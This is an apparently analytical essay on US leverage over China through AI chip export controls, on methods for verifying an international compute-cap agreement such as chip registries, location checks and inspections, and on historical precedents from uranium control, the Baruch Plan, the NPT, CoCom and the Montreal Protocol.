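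According to Rhodium Group, Huang and others who favor selling chips to China argue that export controls push the country to build its own chip industry. If Chinese developers can't buy Nvidia's chips, they have to buy Huawei's, which gives Huawei the income and experience to improve them. If they can buy Nvidia's, they write their software for those chips and find it hard to switch.

*AI Exports and the Dream of a “Tech West”* (Fedasiuk, 2026) proposes a compromise in which the US exports compute widely but not to China. This would build dependence in countries with no chip industry to protect, but it would do little to win a pacing agreement from China directly.

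Selling chips creates dependence only if the buyer's government allows it, and so far Beijing has not. After returning from Shenzhen in November, Bessent said there had been "a paucity of orders from the Chinese on the H200s" while China worked on its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He added that China was "probably many years behind".

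His two remarks are hard to reconcile. A country many years behind in chips, whose developers complain of shortages, should want to buy the best chips on offer. Beijing may be accepting a shortage now so that its own chipmakers have customers. Chinese companies could also have ordered few H200s because they could rent or smuggle better chips without promising an American agency anything about how they would use them.

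The remote access rule will help show which explanation is right. If Chinese companies order many more H200s after the February deadline, they were relying on the back doors, and legal sales could become useful leverage once those are shut. If orders stay low, Beijing is putting self-reliance first, and selling chips will not make China dependent. The estimate of a 250% boost assumes that China buys everything it is allowed to buy, so the low orders already weaken it.

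How long the leverage lasts also depends on which part of the supply chain Washington sells. Selling chips to China slows Chinese chipmaking if it takes customers from Huawei, whereas selling chipmaking machines speeds it up. A government that wants its leverage to last could therefore sell or lease some chips and withhold the best machines. People debating whether to withhold or sell often treat the supply chain as one product, which makes the two policies look more opposed than they are.

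### How fast China can make its own chips

China's own chip production is the largest uncertainty in Rhodium's strict scenario, where the gap in 2030 is 17 or 5 depending on how much China produces. That production is still small in 2026. David Feith of the Hudson Institute compares American-led production of about 6.89 million chips, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's B300, with between 62,000 and 160,000 from Huawei. On these figures, Huawei makes 1% to 2% as many.

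Even under generous assumptions, Huawei would remain far behind Nvidia. The Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate, then two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Huawei's chips would then provide about 5% as much total computing power as Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. That percentage would fall even as Huawei made five times as many chips, because Nvidia's chips would improve faster and Nvidia would sell more of them.

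These comparisons are weaker evidence about leverage than they seem. China could resist pressure if Huawei made enough chips for the country to bear losing American ones, even if Huawei did not match Nvidia. Huawei also mainly has to supply China, whereas Nvidia supplies most of the world. Both estimates come from people who want strict controls, and a forecast that a rival cannot catch up is only as reliable as its assumptions about the rival's factories.

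How long the leverage lasts will probably depend mainly on chipmaking machines. China cannot buy EUV lithography machines, and without them each advanced chip takes more steps to make and produces more waste. High-bandwidth memory is another bottleneck. Senators have proposed legislation that would compel allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on exports to Chinese chipmakers. If the allies agreed, a strong increase in Chinese production by 2030 would become less likely. If China develops good substitutes for the machines, or the allies keep selling older ones freely, such an increase becomes quite plausible.

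### Efficient algorithms and open-weight models

A developer with fewer chips can also try to use them more efficiently. Many people concluded that chip controls no longer mattered after DeepSeek-V3 was trained with only a third of the compute that the EU had chosen as its threshold. In early 2025, Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* traced this argument to DeepSeek making a model comparable to OpenAI's o1 at a fraction of the compute cost. If efficient design can replace chips, withholding chips provides less leverage.

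American developers can use better algorithms too, so efficiency does not by itself reduce the ratio of American to Chinese compute, but it does shorten the lead that a given ratio provides. Suppose the compute needed to reach any given level of ability falls to a third each year, and China's compute doubles each year. China's effective compute then grows sixfold a year. If the United States has 7 times as much compute, China reaches today's American level in about 13 months. At 12 times it takes about 17 months, and at 17 times about 19. In this example, raising the ratio from 7 to 17 adds only about six months to the American lead.

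The actual lag seems shorter than that. Wang puts it at six to nine months. Chinese developers can learn from published research and from the outputs of American models, and American companies use a large part of their compute to serve customers. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind as Washington tightens export controls and American companies act against distillation.

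Chinese developers let anyone download many of their best models, which Brookings estimates are several months or more behind the American frontier. The lag may be longer than it appears, because American companies hold back some of their strongest models, such as Mythos 5.

Access to American models gives Washington only weak leverage. A government that loses access, as many did in June 2026, can switch to a Chinese model that is some months behind, at least for work that does not need the most advanced model. It would still need chips to run the Chinese model, and those are mostly American. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that the infrastructure behind the American advantage in chips and cloud services also helps Chinese models spread.

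Chips stay valuable even when models are nearly equal, because compute limits how many copies of a model a country can run. Parrack argues that if American and Chinese models were equally good, the United States could still use about nine times as much AI as China in its economy and armed forces. A Chinese company with an excellent model and too few chips has to turn customers away. Open-weight models and efficient algorithms therefore weaken the argument that chip controls give the United States a long lead much more than they weaken the argument that the controls give it something to trade.

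### China's hold on rare earths

China can respond to a threat to restrict chips by threatening to restrict minerals. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) assesses the AI supply chain from raw materials to applications. It finds that China dominates critical raw materials and connected devices and leads in energy, while the G7 countries and their partners dominate semiconductors and cloud infrastructure. It rates the two sides as equal in AI models.

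According to Stan, the trade truce between Washington and Beijing rests partly on an unwritten bargain in which Washington imposes no new technology restrictions and China keeps exporting critical minerals. The remote access rule put that bargain at risk. China's foreign ministry called the rule contrary to what the two sides had agreed and promised "necessary measures". Beijing had suspended a ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 November, and it could retaliate simply by letting the suspension lapse. American officials were already complaining that rare-earth magnets were arriving too slowly.

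China's hold on minerals has at least partly deterred Washington from using its leverage. Washington suspended its restrictions on affiliates of blacklisted companies to restore rare earth supplies, and it may have delayed action against Megaspeed to protect relations with China. But it issued the remote access rule in the week of a summit, which suggests that China can use minerals to delay American restrictions more reliably than to prevent them.

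China's advantage may also decline. Other countries have deposits of rare earths, and a high price or an export ban gives them a reason to mine and refine their own, just as chip controls give China a reason to build factories. New mines and refineries take years to build, though, so Washington will probably have to consider the threat of a Chinese export ban when it bargains for most of the period Rhodium's scenarios cover.

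### How large the leverage is, and for how long

At the end of 2026, the United States could deprive China of perhaps two-fifths of the compute it would otherwise have in 2027. That would be a serious loss, but nobody outside the Chinese government knows whether it would be worse for China than a pacing agreement. Much of this leverage is new, because before November China could refuse any deal and keep renting and smuggling chips. It still can if the United States does not enforce the rule.

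With strict enforcement and weak Chinese chip production, the leverage would last beyond 2030 and grow in the meantime. With strict enforcement and strong production, it would last until about 2030, when the gap would be down to 5 and probably still narrowing. In that case, Washington would do better to offer a deal in 2027 or 2028 than to wait.

Under a transactional policy, the leverage would last as long as Chinese companies kept renting from American ones, so Beijing would have as much say over it as Washington. The low demand for H200s suggests that Beijing would try to limit that dependence. On the muddled path that Rhodium thinks most likely, enforcement would be patchy and China would lose little by refusing a deal, so the leverage would be small from the start, even if the gap in compute looked large.

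All of these periods would be too long if AI systems soon began to build their successors without human help. Rhodium calls the effect of such automation the fundamental question, because it could give the country in front a decisive lead. The compute each side had at that moment would matter far more than who was making chips in 2030. Washington's leverage would be worth most in the next year or two, when Beijing would also have its strongest reason to cut off minerals. If the effects came gradually, both governments would have several years to bargain.

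Washington's leverage over most other countries is stronger than its leverage over China and should last longer. Bessent expects the United States to have 80% of the world's computing power by 2028, according to IANS's *US to have 80 per cent of global computing power by 2028* (2026). Huawei cannot yet make enough chips for China, so it has few to offer Brazil or Malaysia. Neither country can retaliate by cutting off rare earths. For the rest of the decade, the supplier governments could probably use access to chips to get such countries to adopt common safety tests, even if they never got China to accept a pacing agreement.

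## Whether control of chips makes an agreement possible to check

Even if the United States has enough leverage to make China want a pacing agreement, each side will sign only if it can tell whether the other is cheating. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* recounts an interviewer asking Vice President Vance whether the United States would consider pausing AI development if the risks became intolerable. He said he did not know, because China might not pause too.

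Chips could make an agreement easier to check because inspectors can count chips but not ideas. The supplier governments could also record nearly every advanced chip before it left the factory. How much this would help depends on how many chips a cheater would need and whether China would let anyone look for them.

### Following a chip from the factory to the data centre

A verification scheme would begin with the manufacturer, which would give each AI chip a unique identifier and enter it in a registry with the buyer's name. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, thinks a basic registry would need reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. None of them is Chinese, so this registry would miss the chips that Huawei makes in China.

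After that, each owner reports any sale or transfer, creating a chain of custody. If a chip disappears, the last recorded owner has to explain why. The records are easiest to keep near the factory, because Nvidia and the server makers sell through a few large distributors, which then supply many small resellers around the world. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates document checks as the least effective way to confirm where chips are, because sellers can forge documents.

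Random audits test whether the records are true. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that American officials could pick a chip by its serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send it to a nearby US embassy. An owner who had smuggled it to another country would struggle to get it back in time. If 1% of the registered chips are missing, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. But audits only cover chips in the registry, and a treaty would need a more neutral inspection site than a US embassy.

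Chips can also help verify their own location. A trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so a chip that replies within that time can be at most 150 kilometres away. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that a network of such servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which is tiny compared with chipmakers' profits. Nvidia is developing a version for its Blackwell chips. In March 2026 a committee of the House of Representatives unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported AI chips. The method works only once a chip is installed and connected to a network, so it cannot track chips in transit.

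Inspectors can then visit data centres, count the chips and compare their serial numbers with the registry. Visits are effective but expensive, and inspectors have to confirm that the equipment works. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with smuggling chips to China. The scheme allegedly used non-working replicas in place of servers that had already left.

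Counting chips does not show what they are doing, because the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions with an old one. Companies do not want foreign inspectors to read their code, but inspectors could instead infer what the chips are doing from power use and network traffic. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that software has identified training with 95% accuracy when the operator cooperates, but nobody has systematically tested it on an operator who is trying to disguise what the chips are doing.

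Operators could instead declare what they ran and let inspectors repeat parts of it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all traffic between a group of chips and the outside world, so that inspectors could check the declaration against the recording. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which the operator commits to its records in advance and inspectors check random samples of them on computers with no outside connection.

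### Belfield's two institutions

Belfield proposes building these checks into two institutions modelled on those that govern nuclear technology. An International AI Agency would set safety standards, monitor whether states and companies met them, and help share the benefits of AI. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, the supplier countries would refuse to sell large quantities of advanced chips to states that did not meet the agency's standards.

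He expects both to grow in phases:

| Phase | International AI Agency | Secure Chips Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | National AI safety institutes test frontier models | Chip identifiers and a registry |
| 2 | The institutes share data and test models together | Chain of custody and random audits |
| 3 | Governments agree on standards at the AI summits | Security features built into chips, such as location checks |
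| 4 | The agency starts to monitor compliance, partly by remote checks | Members withhold chips from states outside the agency |
| 5 | Trial audits and inspections of data centres | |

Safety institutes have tested frontier models since Belfield wrote. But his third phase relied on the AI summits, which shifted away from safety at the 2025 Paris summit. Location checking is the most active part of the chip plan, and Congress wants it as a way to stop chip smuggling.

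Belfield thought the agency was more likely to consist of American allies than to include China. His reasons were the general US-China rivalry, China's objection to the chip controls, and American fears of espionage. An agency without China could still harmonise standards among the allies, but it could not verify a pacing agreement.

He also acknowledges that the chip agreement would encourage smuggling and divide the world into states that are allowed advanced chips and states that are not. But he argues that it would be less hostile to China than the export controls of 2024, because China could regain access by meeting the standards. That offer gives China less reason to agree now that Washington has approved H200 sales without requiring any safety standards.

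### A draft treaty led by the United States and China

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2025), proposes halting progress towards AI far more capable than people until someone knows how to make it safe. The United States and China would lead the coalition from the beginning, and each could veto its decisions.

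The draft agreement bans any training run above 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek-V3 used about three times that much compute. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The ban on further training of existing models starts at 10²³ operations.

Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Governments would have 120 days to find these groups of chips, move them where necessary and submit a register, which they would update at least every 90 days. They would give two weeks' notice before moving AI chips, and even a broken chip would count as working until officials had certified its destruction. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but could not easily join as a state,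 so it would accept inspections under a separate arrangement, as it does for its nuclear facilities.

The draft also restricts research into better AI algorithms, which Scher and colleagues concede is "controversial and normally a bad idea". They think it is necessary because algorithmic progress has cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by about two thirds each year. Without the restriction, a fixed compute cap would allow increasingly dangerous models.

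Scher and colleagues accept that governments are not ready to sign such an agreement, and propose building up to it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures that would require little from governments. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) gives a good reason to begin before the system is complete. If inspectors already have some legal powers and precedents, governments can close the gaps quickly once they want to.

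### How many hidden chips would break a cap

An H100 can perform at most 990 trillion operations a second in the number format that Scher and colleagues use. The H200, which Washington now licenses for China, has about the same speed. Chips are rarely fully busy during training, so suppose they run at 40% of their maximum. In a day, each chip would then perform:

0.4 × 990 trillion × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁹ operations

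One chip would take about 29,000 days to reach 10²⁴ operations, and about 290 chips would take 100 days. Someone with only the 16 chips that the draft leaves unmonitored would need five years.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that attributes about 1.12 million AI chips to China. The table treats each chip as one H100 and shows how many could go undetected before a secret project could exceed the cap within 100 days. It includes the cap of 10²⁵ that *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes, and 10²⁷, the loosest cap that Koopmanschap and Barten found in rival proposals.

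| Cap on a training run (operations) | Hidden chips needed to break it in 100 days | Share of China's chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 0.03% |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 0.3% |
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 2.6% |
| 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 26% |

Inspectors would have to account for more than 99.97% of China's chips to enforce the strictest cap, but only about three-quarters to enforce the loosest. China would have an even harder time checking the United States, because the five largest American owners hold roughly 14 million H100-equivalents, of which 290 chips are only 0.002%. The more compute America has, the easier it would be to hide a project there, which gives Beijing a reason to demand more access than it offers.

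A small breach of the cap might not matter much, because with today's algorithms, a model trained on slightly more than 10²⁴ operations would be weaker than some that anyone can already download. The danger is a hidden project that goes far beyond the cap.

Satellites can set some limit on the size of such a project. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, analysts can reliably spot data centres with more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents, mainly by their cooling equipment, while smaller ones look much like ordinary buildings. They note that this figure rests on a single analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better. If it is right, an undetected site with just under 10,000 chips could perform about 3.4 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. That is 34 times the cap in the draft treaty, and more than the roughly 2 × 10²⁵ that Belfield gives for GPT-4. Satellites are therefore not enough to enforce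 the cap that Scher and colleagues want. Even a looser cap could be evaded if developers learned to train large models across many small sites.

Verification would depend mainly on chip registries, which would start with large gaps. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that about a million would remain unaccounted for after a more thorough search. A single project with all of those chips could exceed even the 10²⁷ cap in about a month, though it is very unlikely that any project has them all.

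Smuggled chips are a more realistic concern. The SemiAnalysis estimate implies that some 750,000 to a million restricted Nvidia chips are in China. Beijing could find and declare these chips, but Washington would have no reliable list to check the declaration against.

Checking compliance would get harder each year as algorithms improved. At the rate of progress that Scher and colleagues cite, a cap of 10²⁶ would have to drop to about 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years to block the same models, and the share of China's chips that could safely go unseen would fall from 2.6% to 0.3%. Governments that refused to restrict research would therefore have to improve inspections greatly within a few years or accept that the agreement only delayed dangerous models.

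### Which methods are ready

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) finds that most of the methods it surveys need years of research, but that physical access can often replace the missing technology. For example, an inspector in a data centre can confirm that the machines are there without relying on tamper-proof chips.

The table combines their findings with the more recent assessments by Ansari and by Avellar and Grunewald:

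| Method | State of the technology | What the inspected state has to allow |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | In use | Nothing |
| Inspectors and cameras that count chips | Ready now | Entry to its data centres |
| Chip registry and custody records | Feasible soon | Reports from chip owners |
| Location checks by signal delay | Basic prototype; Nvidia is developing a product | Software on its chips that answers foreign servers |
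| Slower connections between groups of chips, so that they can run models but not train large ones | Needs small changes to existing equipment | Physical access, but not access to code |
| Rerunning declared work | Needs a data centre that both sides trust | Protected access to code and data |
| Tamper-proof meters on chips | 18 months to four years to develop, then about four more to spread | Monitoring devices inside its computers |

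A government could verify an agreement fairly soon if it accepted inspectors in its data centres, but it would have to wait for better hardware if it wanted to keep them out. On Ansari's figures, metered chips would become widespread between 2032 and 2034 if development began now. If Chinese chip production grows quickly, Washington could lose much of its bargaining power before the least intrusive checks were ready. Scher and colleagues are more optimistic. They think that once the necessary devices were developed, engineers could retrofit existing chips in one to two years if governments were already tracking the chips.

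Much of the research aims to make inspection less intrusive. Lawfare describes methods of computing on private data that let an inspector confirm a result without seeing the data. One scheme in the Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* needs only simple verification hardware in data centres and one jointly verified data centre for the sensitive calculations. Engineers also need to know what to check. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, written by a developer of such tools, asks governments and companies to say which claims matter most, because some tools can verify only one kind. Governments could do this now, without agreeing to any limits.

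### Why the rival has to agree

Suppliers can do some of this without China's consent. They can register new chips, require location checks on exports and refuse to sell to owners who fail an audit. Koopmanschap and Barten think suppliers could halt production of new chips as a last resort, because so few factories make them. Scher and Thiergart add that export controls concentrate AI compute in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to take part. Without the suppliers' help, a country could declare all its chips and then secretly buy more.

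*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) separates methods that need little or no access to the inspected country from those that need its approval. Checking most of what the suppliers cannot see requires methods that need approval. The suppliers have no record of chips made in China, and they cannot tell what any chip there is doing. Even at the low estimate, Huawei's production in 2026 would be equivalent to 62,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, more than enough to break a cap of 10²⁶ in 100 days. Only the Chinese government can give inspectors access to Huawei's factories and customers.

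Washington would have to consent too. Under the draft treaty, a Chinese inspector inside an American data centre could refuse permission for an American company's training run. An administration that rejects centralised international control of AI is unlikely to accept that. A milder agreement might only let inspectors count chips and report what they found, but Chinese officials would still be entering buildings that hold some of America's most valuable secrets.

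Avellar and Grunewald argue that governments can use export enforcement to test the tools for a later treaty. This makes sense technically, but if Chinese officials first see tools such as location checks used to enforce American controls, they may not trust them in a treaty. In July 2025, after American lawmakers proposed location checks, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chips. Ansari expects similar resistance to chips that a foreign government could switch off remotely.

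Gomes blames strict controls for smuggling, which makes chips harder to count. A legal buyer could agree to register its chips and admit inspectors as a condition of sale. If Washington sold more H200s to China on those terms, it would have less to withhold in a later negotiation but would know more about where China's chips were. A government preparing for a pacing agreement might reasonably accept that tradeoff, though one that expected talks to fail would probably prefer to withhold the chips.

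Controlling chips could also delay the need for an agreement. Scher and Thiergart point out that if strict export controls and good security kept the United States ahead, it could govern frontier AI through its own laws for a while. But Chinese models are only about six to nine months behind, so the delay would be short.

Some Chinese and Western researchers are already working on verification together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026) examines checks based on human oversight, technical proofs and the infrastructure itself. It concludes that the two countries still need to find arrangements acceptable to both, and discusses how to develop technology that both would trust. Joint development could ease the suspicion that Nvidia met in 2025, because Chinese engineers could examine a monitoring device before anyone installed it in a Chinese data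 centre.

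## What earlier attempts to govern through supply show

Nobody knows whether China would open its data centres to inspectors in return for chips, because no government has offered that trade. But states have used their control of other goods to seek common rules, or to hold back a rival. The three cases closest to AI chips are nuclear material, the Western embargo on technology for the Soviet bloc, and the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. They differ in who controlled the supply and for how long, whether an agreement followed, and whether that control caused it.

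### Buying up the world's uranium

General Leslie Groves, who ran the American atomic bomb project, tried to keep uranium away from everyone else. In 1944 the United States and Britain set up the Combined Development Trust to buy rights to uranium and thorium ore around the world. The Trust secured exclusive rights to the ore from the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo. Groves had staff gather information on deposits in more than fifty countries. The project sent tens of millions of dollars through his personal bank account to hide the spending from Congress, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014).

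On 3 December 1945 Groves reported in *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman* (1945) that the Trust's group of countries controlled 97% of uranium output from the countries then producing it. But he put the group's share at only 35% for the large, low-grade deposits that might come into production in ten years or more if cost were no object. Russia and Argentina had the rest. Groves thought Russia could probably not use its own ore "unless costs of production are completely disregarded".

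Stalin did disregard them. Ten days before Groves wrote, the Soviet Union had signed a secret treaty to buy the uranium from Czechoslovakia's mines at Jáchymov, as the historian Zeman recounts in *Czech Uranium and Stalin's Bomb*. The richest deposits in Europe, which nobody had known about that August, lay across the border in Soviet-occupied Saxony. In 1948 nearly half of Jáchymov's 7,966 workers were German prisoners of war, and from 1949 the Czechoslovak government sent convicts too, many of them political prisoners. By 1948 the Soviet Union had enough ore for its bomb programme, and it tested its first bomb in August 1949.

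Control of the uranium supply lasted about three years after Groves's report. It probably slowed the Soviet project, which was very short of ore at first, but it did not lead to an international agreement.

The 97% figure was also a poor guide to how long the hold would last. Groves assumed that an atomic project needed a working stock of at least 100 tons of uranium and thorium, so the Soviet Union only had to find enough to get started. Feith's estimate that Huawei makes 1% to 2% as many AI chips as American-led producers could mislead in the same way. But a frontier developer needs more compute every year to keep up, so a small supply of chips is worth less to it than a small supply of uranium was to Stalin.

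Denial also harmed a third country. Zeman argues that Jáchymov's uranium helped Stalin decide to bind Czechoslovakia more closely to the Soviet Union. There is a similar worry that China might move against Taiwan to gain control of TSMC. But TSMC's factories would soon need foreign parts and engineers, while an occupied mine can keep producing with forced labour.

### The Baruch Plan

The United States offered to give up the atomic bomb while it was the only country that had one. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) lists seven proposals for controlling nuclear technology between July 1944 and June 1946. The most influential, the Acheson-Lilienthal plan of March 1946, would have had an international authority control the raw materials and run every dangerous plant. The plan relied on openness and cooperation more than punishment, according to Los Alamos National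 Laboratory.

Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a tougher version to the United Nations that June. Violators would face punishments that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto, and the United States would give up its bombs only in stages, as the new controls began to work. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states ban the bomb and destroy existing ones before controls began. The Soviet Union abstained when the UN's atomic energy commission voted on Baruch's plan on 31 December, and by early 1947 the plan had no realistic chance of adoption, according to the US Department of Energy.

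*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that Moscow saw the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Zaidi and Dafoe also blame the plan's failure on the growing Cold War, concerns about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics.

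Baruch's plan is the closest thing to a test of the idea that a government should secure its control first and offer terms afterwards. The Americans held the bomb and, together with their partners, controlled most of the uranium then being mined. Their offer was far more generous than anything Washington has proposed on AI. But the Soviet Union would have had to open its mines and laboratories while the Americans still had their weapons. If the later stages never came, it would have lost its secrets and gained nothing. In the earlier bargaining example, the Soviet Union corresponds to a rival that puts a low value on *q*, the chance that the supplier keeps its promise.

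The failure suggests that it would be very hard to persuade China to accept a pacing agreement in which it stops first and the United States shares its technology later. It doesn't prove that better terms would have worked, because Stalin expected to have his own bomb soon and might have rejected any plan.

### Reactors in return for inspections

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 came after control of the uranium supply had ended. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them (Article II) and accept IAEA inspections (Article III). In return, Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits the parties to the "fullest possible exchange" of it. The nuclear powers promise in Article VI to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

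Article III also bars suppliers from providing nuclear material or specialised equipment to a state without nuclear weapons unless inspectors can monitor the material. This rule originally left a large gap, because a country could refuse the treaty and still buy a reactor. It had to accept inspections of that reactor, but not of its other nuclear facilities.

In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied in return for little more than a promise of peaceful use. Seven supplier governments responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on common conditions for nuclear exports. The seven included the United States and the Soviet Union, which shows that rivals can coordinate as suppliers when neither wants a third country to get the technology. In 1992 the group decided that most buyers would have to accept inspections of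 all their nuclear activities. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would apply much the same condition to chips.

There is some evidence that access to technology changed what states did. Canada would sell South Korea a reactor only if the country ratified the NPT, which it did in April 1975. But the United States, whose troops South Korea relied on, was also pressing it to ratify. Many other governments had no wish to build a bomb, or expected an ally to protect them. Access to reactors made the treaty more attractive, but probably explains only part of why about 190 states joined.

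The superpowers wanted the treaty for reasons that had little to do with supply. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the NPT became possible only once the United States and the Soviet Union were vulnerable to each other's weapons and both wanted to stop others from getting them. The AI equivalent would be an agreement in which the United States and China, each with powerful models, set conditions for everyone else. That would be useful, but it would not limit the two countries that matter most, just as the NPT left both superpowers free to build thousands more warheads.

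Suppliers also found it hard to remain both reliable and dominant. The United States enriched most of the uranium for reactors in non-communist countries until the 1970s. In 1974 it stopped taking new orders because its plants were fully booked. Customers looked elsewhere, and in 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil reactors together with the technology to enrich and reprocess its own fuel. The United States had not intended to punish Brazil, but customers have a reason to leave a supplier they find unreliable, whatever the cause.

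Suppliers also waived their conditions for political reasons. In 2008 the United States urged the Nuclear Suppliers Group to exempt India from its rule on full inspections, and the group did so although India had never joined the NPT. Countries that had accepted the conditions decades earlier then had reason to question what they had gained by complying.

### CoCom and the embargo on the Soviet bloc

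The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, resembles today's chip controls more closely. From 1949 to 1994 the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan agreed on lists of technology to keep from the Soviet bloc, including computers and advanced machine tools. CoCom had 17 members by the end. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) describes it as a "gentlemen's agreement" that never became a treaty, because some governments wanted to play down how far they were restricting trade.

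The suppliers coordinated for 45 years, but many restricted goods still got through. In the 1970s the members approved thousands of exceptions a year. Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, had refused Soviet requests for advanced milling machines, but changed its mind after learning that French companies were breaking the rules by selling similar ones. Together with the Norwegian state company Kongsberg, it supplied equipment that helped Soviet shipyards make submarine propellers too quiet for NATO to track.

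Estimates of how much CoCom slowed the Soviet Union are rough. In 1978 Maurice Mountain, who had directed the Pentagon's export control work, thought controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The Pentagon later calculated that Soviet acquisition of Western technology had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later. *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*, from the American Foreign Service Association, finds little hard evidence either way and notes that the CIA was "consistently bearish" about the controls.

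Lind and Mastanduno think the main Soviet weakness was an economy that could not absorb the technology it bought or stole. Factory managers who tried new methods risked missing their quotas. Chinese companies are much better at using the technology they get, so Lind and Mastanduno expect chip controls to achieve less than CoCom did. Their examples include Huawei's return to making advanced phones and DeepSeek's models. These examples show that China adapts well to a shortage, though its developers were still short of chips in 2026.

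CoCom never produced an agreement with Moscow, but its members were not seeking one. Førland (1991), in *'Economic Warfare' and 'Strategic Goods'*, argues that they wanted to weaken the Soviet military, not to coerce Soviet leaders into changing their conduct. CoCom therefore doesn't count as a failed attempt at the bargain that Salib and Goldstein propose. As in the earlier example, its members followed a policy of always withholding, which gives a rival no reason to sign an agreement.

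Some American officials did want to use the controls as a bargaining tool. Under President Carter, staff at the National Security Council proposed tightening and loosening them in response to Soviet behaviour, and State Department officials at times favoured easing them to encourage arms control. CoCom's other members refused to let it become "a political instrument", and companies complained that they could not plan around controls that Washington switched on and off.

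Disagreement among governments is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to use a coalition of chip suppliers as a bargaining tool. Governments that agree to keep a product from a rival's army may not agree on what to ask for in exchange for access, and they may resist being told when to stop selling. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline with parts made under American licences. Several European governments told the companies to deliver anyway, and the administration gave up within months.

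Keeping the supplier countries together is probably harder now than it was under CoCom. CoCom countries did at most 10% of their trade with the Soviet bloc, while China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. CoCom's decisions also applied to all members at once, whereas the United States announced its chip controls before its partners announced theirs, and Chinese companies used the time to stockpile foreign chipmaking machines.

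However, the embargo did not prevent agreements on other subjects. In December 1987, months after the Toshiba scandal broke, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that eliminated a class of missiles and allowed each side to inspect the other's bases. A rival under embargo can still sign a deal it wants for other reasons, which counts against the strongest version of the claim that control drives states away.

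CoCom governments sometimes allowed the sale of a large computer on condition that Western staff could check how the buyer used it. *High-Performance Computing*, a 1994 study, describes a drawback of taking such oversight too far. If one side completely controls the other's computers, the other side never gets a chance to show that it would behave well without that control. Leasing compute to China on terms that let the US government end access at any moment would have the same drawback.

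### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. CFCs were then common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. A few chemical companies made most of them, and the American firm DuPont alone made about a quarter. But CFCs are fairly easy to make, and India and China had their own factories. The rich countries had no chokepoint that could stop others from producing CFCs, so they used access to their markets as leverage instead.

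The economist Scott Barrett gives the standard explanation of why this worked. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) says that a treaty on a shared problem has to attract members, make them comply and change their behaviour a great deal. Efforts to improve one of these tend to weaken the others. For instance, if negotiators add harsh penalties, states may insist on easier targets.

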